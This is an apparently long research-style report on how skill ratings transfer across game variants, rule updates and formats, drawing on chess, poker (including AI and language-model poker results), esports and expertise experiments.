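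A similar dispute delayed freestyle ratings. The Icelandic chess official Gunnar Bjornsson proposed them to FIDE in 2018, with one rating for all time limits, but TarjeiJS reports that people disagreed over whether there should be three. Lichess uses a single Chess960 rating for all speeds. In the forum thread *Chess960 rating list*, a user complains that top players earn very high ratings in games so short that mouse handling matters more than chess. A gap between a player's ordinary blitz and Chess960 ratings on Lichess could therefore come from the starting positions or from the speed of the games.

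### Puzzles and games

Chess puzzles are a bigger change, because the solver faces a single position and knows there is a solution to find. In the Lichess forum thread *training rating and playing rating*, a user compared the classical and puzzle ratings of 71,820 players who had played at least 100 classical games and attempted at least 100 puzzles, and found a correlation of 0.74. If skills in both had a standard deviation of 300 points, a player 100 points better than another at puzzles would still be the weaker of the two at classical games about 40% of the time.

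The same user found that each extra point of puzzle rating went with 0.7 extra points of classical rating. The slope is below 1 mainly because the correlation between the two ratings was 0.74, rather than because players' classical ratings were closer together. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so classical ratings varied about 0.7/0.74, or 95%, as much as puzzle ratings.

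This was an informal analysis, and another user raised reasonable objections. Some people solve dozens of puzzles when they first sign up and then stop, which leaves them with an outdated puzzle rating. People also differ in how long they spend on each puzzle. Both would tend to lower the correlation, so 0.74 could understate how much skill the two tasks share.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

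A strong chess program can provide the outside standard that ratings lack. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used Rybka, one such program, to evaluate nearly every legal move in games between players of similar rating. They skipped the first eight moves, where players often rely on memory, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table shows how often players at five rating levels chose the program's favourite move, and how much value their moves lost on average in games from 2006 to 2009.

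| Rating | Program's first choice | Average loss per move (pawns, scaled) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 45.0% | 0.125 |

Simple counts like these ignore how hard each choice was, so Regan and Haworth also modelled the probability of every move. If a move is δ pawns worse than the best one, it gets a weight

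y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

where s measures how well the player notices small differences and c how consistently the player avoids bad moves. If the best move has probability p₀, the other move has probability p₀^(1/y), and the model picks p₀ so that all the probabilities add up to 1. With only two legal moves, one half a pawn worse than the other, the fitted values imply that a 2700 player finds the better move 86% of the time and a 2000 player 78%.

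One could use this method to compare the same players in two variants. The change in their average loss per move would show whether their overall level of play carried over, and their individual losses would show whether their ranking and the gaps between them did too. The comparison would need a lot of data, because the share of first-choice moves rises by only about 1.4 percentage points for every 100 rating points. Reducing the typical error in that share to the equivalent of 100 rating points would take about 1,250 analysed moves per player, or some 40 games.

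Move quality can also reveal faults in the rating scale. Regan told Krunic that when he plotted ratings against a measure of move quality, the line had a kink near 2000. Below that point, rating gaps overstated the differences in play, which supported FIDE's 2024 decision to compress those gaps.

The program must also play well enough to evaluate the players' moves. Regan and Haworth estimated that theirs, at the search depth they could practically use, played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest of those players. Current programs are far stronger than any human, so this problem has mostly gone.

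Some of the 960 starting positions in freestyle chess are also harder to play than others. Barthelemy evaluated all of them with the chess program Stockfish. White had the advantage in 959, by 0.33 pawns on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The usual starting position was close to average, at 0.28. The typical difference between starts is about a third of White's normal advantage, which is worth only a few percentage points. The extreme evaluations are unreliable, since the one for the start that looked best for White fell from 0.81 pawns to about 0.5 when Stockfish searched further.

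The difficulty of the decisions varies more. For each move, Barthelemy takes the gap Δ between the best and second-best options, in hundredths of a pawn, and calculates

difficulty = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

This measure gives a position 1 bit when its two best moves are equally good, and almost 0 bits when the best move is half a pawn better than the next. Over the first ten moves by each side, the total ranges from 2.6 bits for the easiest starting position to 17.2 for the hardest. Players think for longer in positions that score higher. But when the two best moves are equally good, choosing either one is not an error, so a starting position that is difficult by this measure need not produce more errors.

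Someone comparing average losses in a few freestyle games with those in classical games could therefore mistake a run of hard starts for a drop in skill. Comparing players within the same round reduces the problem, since championship organisers give every board the same start. Some starts are still harder for one side, though, which affects comparisons between a player with White and a player with Black.

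### Who chooses to play

None of these records comes from players randomly assigned to a variant. Jan-Krzysztof Duda and Nihal Sarin, both among the 15 highest-rated entrants for the 2026 Karlsruhe open, had no freestyle rating. Nakamura declined to defend his title at the 2026 championship, where most of the other places went to players who had done well in freestyle events the year before.

This kind of selection can make ratings seem to transfer better than they do. Suppose classical and freestyle skill have a correlation of 0.9 among all players, but only those who do better at freestyle than their classical skill predicts keep playing it. In the shared-skill model, the correlation among those who stay is about 0.96, and their average freestyle skill is about 105 points higher than the average for all players with the same classical skill. A federation that used their results to predict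 everyone else's would overestimate how well the others would play and be too confident about how they would rank.

Players who choose a variant usually also practise it. A player's hundredth freestyle game reflects what they learned in the first 99, and people who expect to do badly may never play that many. Established freestyle ratings are therefore poor evidence of how well a classical player would do in their first game from a shuffled starting position.

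## Poker results across formats, stack sizes and opponents

Luck affects poker so much that a player's results over six months are a poor guide to the next six, even when the rules and stakes stay the same. Any comparison between formats has to allow for this.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards and everyone shares up to five public ones, which appear in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. At each turn they can fold (give up the hand), match the current bet or raise it. A player wins the pot by having the best five-card hand at the end, or earlier if everyone else folds. Before each hand, two players make forced bets called the small blind and the big blind, which is twice as large. A player's stack is the chips they have available, and in no-limit games they can bet all of it at any turn (going all in). Success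 is usually measured in big blinds won per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at about 5.

### How long skill takes to show

*Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) used records of 76.9 million hands of online no-limit Texas hold'em, played for cash between October 2009 and September 2010. It compared win rates in the first six months with those in the next six for the 20,632 people who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first period and were still playing in the second. The rank correlation was 0.10. It rose to 0.13 with an adjusted measure that gives less weight to a high win rate over few hands.

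Large groups were much more predictable than individuals, because good and bad luck cancel out. As a group, players who had been in the top tenth went on to win 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands, and those who had been in the bottom tenth lost 5.9. Differences in skill are therefore real and fairly lasting, but a typical player's record is too short to show them.

The study also estimated how many hands it takes for skill to outweigh luck. It drew random hands from the later results of players who had earlier ranked in the top 1% and the bottom 1%. The better group was ahead three times out of four after 1,471 hands, or about 19 to 25 hours at one table. The two groups' win rates differed by 21 big blinds per 100 hands. Halving that difference quadruples the number of hands needed, so if two players' win rates differed by 5 big blinds per 100 hands, it would take about 26,000 hands for the better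 player to be ahead as often.

If players had equally short records in two poker formats, their results could have a correlation of about 0.1 even if the formats required identical skills.

### Smaller stacks and narrower gaps

*Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) studied two-player tournaments played on PokerStars from 2014 to 2017. Both players start with the same number of chips, 1,500 in regular tournaments and 500 in "hyper turbo" ones, and play until one of them has them all. The blinds start at 10 and 20 chips in both formats, so players begin with 75 big blinds in regular tournaments and 25 in hyper turbos. Hyper turbos also give players less time for each decision. The tournaments were either Texas hold'em or Omaha, in which players get four private cards and must use exactly two of them.

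Lambrecht calculated a separate set of Elo ratings for each format, choosing the value of K that best predicted the results. The table covers players with at least 25 matches. The last two columns are for a player better than 99% of the others and one better than only 1%.

| Format | Entry fee | Players | Standard deviation of ratings | Better player's chance of winning a match | Matches needed* |
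|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Texas, 1,500 chips | $3.50 | 1,883 | 22.9 | 66.9% | 5 |
| Texas, 500 chips | $3.50 | 5,117 | 5.4 | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas, 500 chips | $60 | 617 | 4.8 | 54.1% | 67 |
| Omaha, 1,500 chips | $3.50 | 153 | 28.6 | 68.8% | 3 |
| Omaha, 500 chips | $3.50 | 2,950 | 6.7 | 55.4% | 39 |

*\*For the better player to have more than a 75% chance of winning most of them*

In both Texas and Omaha, the ratings in the short format were less than a quarter as spread out as in the regular one. This is a clear failure of spread transfer, but players need not have become more alike in how well they play each hand. Suppose each hand moves a random number of chips between the players, with an average of m in the better player's favour and a variance of v. If both start with S chips, the better player's odds of winning the match are about

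e^(2mS/v) to 1

Rating gaps on the logarithmic Elo scale are then proportional to the stack size S. Cutting stacks to a third would reduce the standard deviation in Texas hold'em from 22.9 to 7.6, even if every player's advantage per hand stayed the same. The model is crude because it ignores that blinds rise during a match and that players with small stacks go all in more often, but it suggests that shorter matches explain most of the drop to 5.4.

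The stricter clock may explain some of the rest, but Lambrecht could not separate its effect from that of the stacks. The rating method may also exaggerate the drop. Everyone starts with the same rating, and when results depend more on luck, the K that predicts results best is smaller, so ratings move apart more slowly. About half of the rated players had played roughly 50 matches or fewer.

Lambrecht's figures don't test order transfer, because the study did not match players between formats.

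### The same players in tournaments and cash games

Potter van Loon and colleagues came closer to following the same people across formats by looking up their cash-game players on SharkScope, a website that rates people's ability in online poker tournaments. They found ratings for 79% of the players.

Tournament ratings predicted later cash-game results only very weakly. They explained 0.4% of the variance in the adjusted measure of results (a correlation of about 0.06), while earlier cash-game results explained 4.9% (a correlation of about 0.22).

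Luck in the later cash games lowers both correlations, so it can't explain the large gap between them. If tournaments and cash games required exactly the same skill, more than nine-tenths of the variation in tournament ratings would have to be noise. The skills therefore probably differ, but SharkScope does not publish its formula, and its ratings may partly reflect something other than skill. The comparison also mixes many kinds of tournament, so it doesn't show how much players' ranks would change if only the stack size changed.

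### Exploitability

Computer programs can play enough hands to remove most of the noise from their results. Researchers can sometimes also inspect a program's strategy directly and measure its exploitability, which is how much the strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beating it.

Suppose people play rock-paper-scissors for one chip a game. A player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone, so that player's exploitability is 0. A second player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half of those games and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of a chip per game. A third player always chooses rock and loses a chip to the same opponent every game. The second and third players both break even against the first, so we can't tell from those games which of them is more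 exploitable.

The first player's strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by changing. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In two-player poker, a player using it will at least break even on average if the players alternate positions.

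Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which programs play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the two played each other, neither won by more than 2 big blinds per 100 hands, but Act1 was less exploitable by about 130 big blinds per 100 hands (1,300 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit researchers often use).

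The second figure comes from local best response, a method that Lisý and Bowling (2016) devised in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* because the game is far too large to search for the best possible opponent. The method needs access to the target program's strategy, meaning how likely the program is to take each action with each possible pair of private cards. It starts by assuming that the program is equally likely to hold any possible pair. After each of the program's actions, the method multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then picks the most profitable action for itself, assuming that nobody will bet again.

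Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and local best response has an even chance of having the better hand. If nobody bets again, it can expect to collect half of the pot, or 5. If it bets 10 instead, the program will fold half the time. When the program calls, it tends to have good cards, so local best response wins only 40% of the time. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6

Local best response therefore bets. It plays by the normal rules, so the best possible opponent must win at least as much as it does. The winnings of local best response are thus a lower bound on exploitability.

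With its most effective settings, local best response won 330 big blinds per 100 hands against Act1 and 402 against Slumbot, two of the best programs in the competition. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in half of the hands and half a big blind in the others, or 75 per 100 hands. Both programs therefore lost more than four times as much as they would have by always folding.

The 130-point difference between Act1 and Slumbot is less certain. In the settings that Moravčík and colleagues list, Act1 looked 12 to 142 points less exploitable. In another of Lisý and Bowling's tests, where local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes from the first round onward, Act1 lost 167 points more than Slumbot. That setting tends to make local best response bet too early, so it probably understated Slumbot's weaknesses. Still, comparing two lower bounds can't prove which program is more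 exploitable.

The competition programs were vulnerable mainly because they treated similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve in advance. DeepStack, developed by Moravčík and colleagues, works out its strategy for each situation as it arises. It beat 33 professional players by 49 big blinds per 100 hands over about 45,000 hands, and local best response lost to it by at least 35 big blinds per 100 hands.

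### Changing the bets, the stacks or the number of players

A program shown to have low exploitability in one game is protected against new opponents only in that game. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that distinguished every possible hand but had prepared for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. Against opponents limited to those actions, it would lose at most 9 big blinds per 100 hands on average. It lost 240 per 100 hands to an opponent that used the local best response method and could make other bet sizes in the last two rounds. The program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as a familiar one, which made it far more exploitable.

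In the four-action game, local best response lost 54 to the same program, even though the best possible opponent would have won. So its failure against DeepStack doesn't show that DeepStack has no weaknesses.

Changing the stack sizes can also turn a good strategy into a bad one. Suppose the player in the small blind always goes all in, and the opponent calls only with the best 2% of hands and wins 80% of those calls. The all-in player wins the big blind in the other 98% of hands and loses an average of 0.6 stacks when called. With stacks of 10 big blinds, the strategy gains 0.98 − 0.02 × 6, or 0.86 big blinds per hand. With stacks of 200, it loses 1.42 big blinds per hand, almost three times the loss from folding the small blind. The opponent's best strategy changes too, because calling so rarely is a mistake when stacks are small.

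DeepStack's results all come from games in which both players started every hand with 200 big blinds, so they don't show how well it would play with other stack sizes. One remedy is to train a program on the variation it will face. Provost and colleagues say that GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program, learned to play with many different stack and bet sizes. It beat Slumbot by 19 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands, though only at the competition's usual stack size.

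With three or more players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losing. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone whose choice matches nobody else's pays one chip to each of the others. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching, and the same is true of everyone choosing tails. But if one player chooses heads and the other two choose tails, the first player loses two chips, even though all three are following equilibrium strategies.

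There is little direct evidence of how much this matters when a poker program moves to a larger table. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) compared several programs' decisions with a reference strategy for three to six players. One program, trained with a standard equilibrium-finding method, matched the reference less well as the number of players grew, while a variant of that method held up better. But the reference was a rule of thumb that assumed opponents' hands were independent, so differing from it was not necessarily a mistake.

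Low exploitability also does not mean that a program will win the most. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to find its opponents' weaknesses from their earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game, it won about 1 big blind per hand against a set of flawed opponents. A version trained only against strong copies of itself, without access to earlier hands, won about half as much. A ranking by winnings against weak players can therefore differ from a ranking by exploitability, even if the rules are identical.

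### Poker between language models

Noise can easily affect rankings in poker contests between language models. In the 2025 PokerBattle event, nine models played about 3,800 hands each. If luck mattered as much as it did in the cash games Potter van Loon and colleagues studied, each model's win rate was uncertain by about 27 big blinds per 100 hands in either direction.

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested nine models over 100 hands each of two-player poker. GPT-5 mini had the highest average return, equivalent to 236 big blinds per 100 hands. When professionals played DeepStack, their raw results had margins of error of about 60 or more big blinds per 100 hands, even after 3,000 hands. After only 100 hands, those margins would be more than 300, so GPT-5 mini's lead could easily have been luck.

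In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 180,000 hands each in two-player games with stacks of 100 big blinds. They dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players swapping seats, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands.

Language models also played chess, and for the nine with published results in both games, the rank correlation between chess and poker is only about 0.12. Gemini 3 Pro came first of the nine in chess and seventh in poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 came eighth in chess and fourth in poker. Chess and poker are very different games, so this is little evidence about close variants.

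Provost and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison. They had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI with stacks of 200 big blinds, and used a method that removes much of the luck from the results. Three models took part in both tests.

| Model | Win rate against nine other models | Win rate against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | +27 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | −22 |
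| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −30 |

Grok 4 did best of the three against other models and worst against GTO Wizard AI, losing about as much as a program that folded whenever it could. The uncertainty in that result was ±15, so bad luck is unlikely to explain all of the reversal.

The opponents probably explain part of the difference. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents in Game Arena, but it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player. Its high average came from large wins over a few opponents, and models can't win that easily against GTO Wizard AI. The stack sizes and instructions also differed. Game Arena's models could see up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent, including that opponent's cards, and were instructed to exploit any weaknesses they found. Provost and colleagues' models played each hand separately.

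Instructions may also affect how well a model plays in absolute terms. The best model in Provost and colleagues' test, a version of GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands with a simple prompt. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (2026) reported expert-level play from newer models that received relevant poker advice at each decision but no extra training.

Neither Game Arena nor the GTO Wizard test measures how exploitable the models are. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can't take full advantage of a predictable one, just as the balanced rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Provost and colleagues found that language models vary their play much less than GTO Wizard AI does, and they expect that an opponent who adapted to the models could win far more.

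## Esports ratings across game modes and rule updates

Chess and poker players choose which variants to play, and that choice can make ratings seem to transfer better than they do. Esports (competitive video games) partly avoid this problem because a publisher can change the characters, weapons or maps for everyone on a known date. Researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare results just before and just after it. Many people also play several modes of the same game.

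Rule updates are an imperfect experiment because players switch characters afterward and publishers base the changes on how people have been playing. Online services also match players of similar skill, so someone who gets worse soon meets weaker opponents and goes back to winning about half the time.

### TrueSkill 2 and skill in other modes

Elo's formula compares two players, and Microsoft developed the TrueSkill rating system for video games that involve more. TrueSkill represents a player's skill as a bell curve, with the average as the best estimate and the width as the uncertainty in that estimate. If each mode has its own rating, someone with a thousand games in one mode is treated as a newcomer in the next. Because games use these ratings to arrange fair matches, a strong player rated as a beginner will make some matches unfair until the rating rises to match their skill.

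*TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) extended TrueSkill to estimate a player's skill in one mode partly from their skill in others. Under the shared-skill model, this should help when skills in two modes are closely correlated, because a player's results in one then give a useful estimate of their skill in the other before they have played it.

TrueSkill 2 correctly predicted 68% of match results in the shooting game Halo 5, while the original TrueSkill predicted 52%. Besides players' results in other modes, the new system used their experience, how many opponents they killed, whether they played in a squad and how often they quit. The gain of 16 percentage points comes from all these additions together, so it doesn't show how much the other modes contributed. The original's 52% may also understate its general accuracy, because results are hard to predict when matchmaking has already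 paired players with similar ratings.

Neither figure is a correlation between people's skills in two modes. The studies of updates and regions below don't give one either, because they don't compare the same people's ratings across modes.

### How updates affect players and characters

League of Legends, Dota 2 and Heroes of the Storm are similar games in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character from a pool of 90 or more. Frequent updates make some characters stronger and others weaker.

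*Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Burghardt and colleagues, 2021) studied 62 versions of League of Legends using 437,000 matches from 2014 to 2016. The study compared matches before and after each update, then used an algorithm to find groups of players whom the update affected differently. Two updates stood out, raising the average player's kills by 0.5 and by more than 0.4 per match. An update that makes fights deadlier can raise everyone's kills, so these increases don't necessarily mean that players improved.

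He and colleagues concluded that updates widened the gap between strong and weak players, but their evidence is weak. Players who had previously averaged more kills tended to gain more, but the p-values were slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Kills are also a poor measure of the gap. If an update raises everyone's kills by 10%, a player who averages eight gains 0.8 and one who averages three gains only 0.3, even if their chances against each other are unchanged.

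The effect of a single update on one person's rank is hard to measure. Segan, Pysher and Lipson (2026), in *Drafting for the Players*, estimated that in Heroes of the Storm, a player's win–loss record with a character needs about 74 games before half of its variation reflects skill. The median player in their test games had played only 17 games with the character, and new versions came out about once a month.

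They therefore pooled many players and characters and correlated results between pairs of 90-day periods, using Spearman's correction for noise. They measured a character's strength by its win rate among players of a similar standard. They measured a player's skill with a character by how much better or worse the player did with it than with their other characters, after allowing for both teams' line-ups. The table includes only characters that the player had used at least 20 times in each period.

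| Time between periods | Correlation in characters' strength | Correlation in players' skill with a character |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 1 year | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 2 years | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Updates probably explain much of the change in characters' strength. Among characters that the updates left alone, strength had a correlation of 0.91 with strength a year later, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 among those changed at least twice. Even an untouched character can become stronger or weaker when its rivals change. For example, He and colleagues found that the win rates of Lucian and Vayne, two popular League of Legends characters who usually play the same position, tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.46.

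The change in players' skill is harder to attribute to updates, because players also practise, take breaks and lose form. These correlations are for skill with particular characters. An overall rating could be more stable because it averages across all of a player's characters.

The bans before each match offer another natural experiment. Teams take turns banning and picking characters, and in 16% of cases a player's best character was gone before they could choose it. These players did 1.99 percentage points worse than the line-ups alone predicted. A model that also used their past records predicted a drop of only 1.45 points. One possible reason for the gap is that players' records with their other characters come mostly from games in which they chose those characters because they suited the circumstances.

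### Predicting results after an update

Segan and colleagues also tested whether their predictions still worked after a game update. They fixed the weights of a model that used both line-ups and players' histories, then applied it to 84,658 games played on the new version. It correctly predicted 62.7% of the results, slightly below its 63.1% on games from the previous spring.

The test was easier than it sounds because the model still received each player's latest results every day, and the researchers left out 7,341 games that included a character new to this version. In a separate test on 60,500 games, they let parts of the model go out of date.

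| Information about characters | Records of players | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Current | Current | 62.7% |
| A year old | Current | 62.2% |
| A year old | A year old | 57.8% |
| Current | None | 56.8% |

Outdated information about the characters worsened predictions by only half a percentage point as long as the players' records were current. Outdated records worsened them much more, mostly because the records were incomplete. About three-quarters of that loss involved players who had no record a year earlier or were now using characters they had not played before. A year-old rating list can therefore predict badly even if the players on it have changed little.

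At the League of Legends world championship, teams play a newly updated version of the game against unfamiliar opponents. Riot Games, which publishes the game and runs the event, released the version for each championship 5 to 21 days before it began. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) covers all ten championships from 2016 to 2025, a total of 1,097 games.

Kwak used a language model to classify 1,090 changes to characters by direction and size (1 to 3). For each team, Kwak multiplied each character's share of the team's recent games by the net change to that character since the last version the team had played, then added up the results. For example, a character used in 40% of a team's games and weakened by 2 contributed −0.8, and a character used in 20% and strengthened by 1 contributed +0.2, so the two together added up to −0.6.

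Some teams had much worse luck with the updates than others. In a typical year, the share of earlier picks that updates had weakened was 23 percentage points higher for the most affected team than for the least affected. But the effect on results is unclear. In an otherwise even game, a team with a one-standard-deviation advantage on Kwak's measure was 1.3 percentage points more likely to win, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +3.7. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more, so a modest effect remains possible. The measure leaves out changes to items and general rules.

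Ratings from the year before each championship correctly predicted the winner of 68.7% of its games. They also ranked the teams fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between the ratings and the final placings. However, the real differences between teams were only about 77% as large as the ratings implied. On Elo's scale, a 200-point lead would shrink to 154 points, reducing the stronger team's expected score from 76% to 71%. The late updates may have contributed to this gap between implied and real differences, but so may errors in the ratings and the shortage of earlier games between regions.

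### When regional pools meet

Professional League of Legends teams play mostly within their own region, such as Korea, China or Europe. This makes ratings from different regions hard to compare, like those of two chess clubs that never play each other. *PandaSkill* (De Bois, Parmentier and colleagues, 2025) collected 37,388 professional games from five years, of which only 904 were from the two annual tournaments where the regions meet.

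De Bois and colleagues addressed this by adding a player's rating within their region to a rating for the region as a whole. Games within a region change only the players' ratings, and games between regions change only the regions' ratings. If Korean teams score 75% against European teams with the same within-region ratings, Korea's regional rating should settle about 190 Elo points above Europe's. Every European player then drops relative to the Koreans on the world list, but the order within Europe stays the same.

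The researchers tried this with two rating methods. One updated players' ratings according to which team won. The other ranked all ten players in a game by their individual statistics, so a player could gain points even when their team lost. The table shows how often each method predicted the winner.

| Ratings based on | Region rating | Games within regions | Games between regions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
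| Team results | No | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Team results | Yes | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Individual performance | No | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| Individual performance | Yes | 64.9% | 70.1% |

Adding the region's rating made little difference to predictions for games within a region, because everyone there shares the same adjustment. For games between regions, it raised the accuracy of the method based on individual performance by 8.4 percentage points. The 1.8-point gain for the method based on team results could be chance, because there were few international games. A rating can therefore seem reliable in nearly all of the available games and still be misleading in the few between separate pools.

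Kwak's results also show how much a team's region matters. A model that used only each team's league correctly predicted the winner in 67.8% of world championship games, almost as many as the full ratings. The full ratings used earlier international games to link the regions, but Korean teams still won 5.2 percentage points more often than predicted against teams from elsewhere, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 10.0.

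Betting markets seem to handle game updates better than statistical models do. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, built a forecasting model from 5,135 games and compared it with market prices for 907 of them. The market was more accurate overall, but in separate comparisons by league and tournament, its lead was statistically clear only at the world championship. Late updates could explain some of the market's advantage there, because the model didn't adjust for game version, and so could differences between regions.

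### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five, an AI system that played Dota 2, beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters and excluded some items that let a player control several units at once. Under similar restrictions, the system then won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public.

OpenAI had also spent several weeks training versions with up to 25 characters. These reached roughly the top 5% of human players and were still improving, but not fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match. Beating the world champions in the restricted game was therefore no guarantee of professional-level play with a somewhat larger pool of characters. The result doesn't measure how much harder the extra characters made the game, because these versions had trained for much less time than the one that beat OG.

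The publisher, Valve, kept updating Dota 2 during the ten months of training. OpenAI's engineers adapted the neural network to each new version, preserving its existing behaviour as far as possible, and continued training rather than starting again. The system's record therefore doesn't show how well a fixed program would cope with an update. It is also hard to compare its later results with its defeats by professionals in August 2018, because it had trained for only about a month and a half by then.

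DeepMind changed the interface of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, between matches. In December 2018 AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. Both sides played the same one of the game's three races, on a single map. AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units at once, while the humans had to move a camera. In January 2019 a version that also had to move a camera lost its only game against Komincz.

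Apart from the camera, the new version had also trained for less time, seven days compared with 14 for the versions that had beaten Komincz in December. By now Komincz had also played five games against those earlier versions. In internal tests, DeepMind rated the camera version almost as highly as the others. Even a program with an 80% chance of beating Komincz would lose a single game one time in five. Komincz won partly by repeatedly raiding AlphaStar's base, which kept drawing its army back. Games against other programs might not have revealed that weakness.

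By October 2019, a new version of AlphaStar that used a camera view and could play all three races ranked above 99.8% of active human players on StarCraft II's official server. It had trained for 44 days and had stricter limits on how fast it could act than the earlier version. This shows that the camera view didn't prevent expert play, but measuring how much it hurt performance would require comparing versions that differed only in the camera.

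## Experiments that changed the rules on human experts

Rating records rarely isolate the effect of one change, because players choose which games to enter and publishers alter many things at once. In an experiment, the researcher decides what changes and which players face it. For example, a psychologist can show the same chess player a position before and after moving a single bishop.

Experimenters can't randomly assign people to ten years of practice, so experts and novices may differ in ways other than practice. Most experiments also use single decisions or memory tasks instead of whole games. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how experts cope with changed rules than of how many points their ratings would change.

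### New rules for bridge

In bridge, two pairs of partners first bid to decide which suit will be trumps and how many tricks one pair must win. They then play 13 tricks. Each player puts down one card per trick, and the winner leads the next. In *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking*, Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial and affected only how the cards looked. Others were deeper, such as having the player of the lowest card lead the next trick.

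According to the summary by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in *Inflexibility of Experts*, novices had more trouble with the superficial changes, while experts had more trouble than novices in adapting to the deep ones. The experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. A likely reason the experts had difficulty is that, unlike people who play one trick at a time, they plan several tricks ahead, and their plans depend on who will lead each trick.

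Accounts of the deep change differ. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* describes a new bidding procedure instead. Either change would disrupt habits that only experienced players have.

Tax rules provide a similar case outside games. Wiley reports that after reading a new law that disqualified some standard business deductions, expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it. According to *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, the new rules made experienced practitioners perform worse, while students learned them quickly and improved.

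Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies don't show that experts are inflexible in their own field, because changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which no one is an expert yet. That is a fair point about flexibility, but anyone who uses an old rating to predict results under new rules is also comparing skill in one game with performance in another.

### Chess players outside their openings

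Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's experiments kept the rules of chess and changed the positions. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compared chess experts of similar general skill who specialised in different openings. The players memorised positions and solved problems, some from their own openings and some from openings they didn't play.

In their own openings, the players performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. That is about 200 Elo points, the difference between a typical grandmaster (2550) and a typical master (2350) in the skill categories that Bilalić and colleagues use. The players also considered fewer moves in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones, and followed each move further ahead.

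A player who leaves a favourite opening won't necessarily lose 200 rating points. The experiment tested positions from the players' specialities, and the advantage of specialising may fade later in a game. The opponent may also be unfamiliar with the position, as in freestyle chess.

### Missing a better move

A familiar solution can also hide a better one. Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People first solved five puzzles that all required the same long method, then got two that also had a shorter solution. More than 80% missed the shorter one. When he then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

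According to Bilalić and colleagues, Saariluoma (1990) found the same effect in chess. Six players saw problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one, and they gave the better one only 11% of the time. Six similar players saw almost the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the better one 69% of the time.

Bilalić and colleagues used this design to measure the effect in rating terms. Their first problem had a famous five-move checkmate, the smothered mate, and a less familiar one in three moves. They asked players for the shortest win and set no time limit. Every grandmaster found the three-move solution, but only half of the international masters and two of the 11 masters did. None of the candidate masters, the next rank down, found it. When the researchers moved a bishop to rule out the smothered mate, everyone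 who had failed found the three-move solution.

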